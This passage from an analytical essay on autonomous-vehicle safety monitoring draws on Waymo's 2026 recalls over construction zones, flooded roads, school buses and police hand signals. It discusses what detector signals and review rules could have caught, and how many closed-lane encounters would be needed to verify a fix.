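Recalls by the robotaxi company Waymo in 2026 help show what outsiders can learn about these signals from real failures. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter motorway construction zones and drive through them at speed. On 11 and 19 April, six Waymo vehicles in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

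Waymo attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other motorway hazards "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. A signal that monitors perception could have helped where the software did not recognise the zone, but not where it detected the cones and the planner gave priority to another hazard. The "and/or" leaves unclear how many events involved each failure.

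Waymo restricted motorway driving after the April incidents and again after those in May. It decided on the recall on 8 June and began updating the software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, changed their priority relative to other hazards, and made the car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. An earlier version of the filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms.

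The filings do not mention confidence, novelty scores or any earlier flags. The detector may have given wrong outputs with ordinary scores, which would call for a better score. A trigger may have saved similar scenes months before, and reviewers may have rejected them because the car had happened to stay in an open lane, which would call for a better review rule. Or Waymo may have known of the weakness and not finished the repair, which would call for a faster response. An engineer could tell which of these happened only by checking the signal logs. The case therefore doesn't prove that the signals failed, but it does show that the company imposed its restrictions after incidents on the road, whatever its signals had detected beforehand.

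The problem recurred in the autumn. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the state's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways on 11 November, citing incidents that occurred despite the corrective actions after May. In one of them, three robotaxis entered an active construction closure near Burlingame. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that a new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and has taken its cars off motorways for now.

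The recurrence is a reason to judge a repair by the number of encounters with the triggering condition instead of by miles or weeks. By the same 3 / n bound, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry to claim with 95% confidence that the updated software enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closed lanes. If the fleet met 500 closed lanes a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean an entry every two days on average. The encounters also need to be found without relying on the car's own recognition of the zone, for example from the road authority's list of closures, because otherwise the count would miss the ones the software failed to recognise.

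The same question about a remedy arises with school buses. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a new inquiry by the regulator into whether the software update worked. Most of the violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

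The flooded-road recall is different because the vehicle detected the hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on 20 April an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles. As an interim remedy, Waymo excluded times and places in which faster roads are more likely to flood, which is a functional restriction in ISO 21448 terms. NHTSA asked the company for an amended report describing the final remedy.

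This filing also gives no internal scores, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the car's estimate of the water had high or low confidence. But the case shows a weakness in how reviewers might sort flags. Suppose a novelty score had flagged an earlier drive through shallower water. A reviewer who checked only whether perception was correct would have found that it was and filed the scene as harmless. Checking also whether the car's response would have been safe in deeper water could have revealed the problem.

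Waymo's November recall over manual traffic control raises a similar difficulty. In the collision Reuters described, a car followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A flicker check that ignores gaps caused by occlusion, to avoid false alarms, would skip that moment. It is unclear from the report whether the car lost track of the officer or kept track of the officer but misjudged the instruction.
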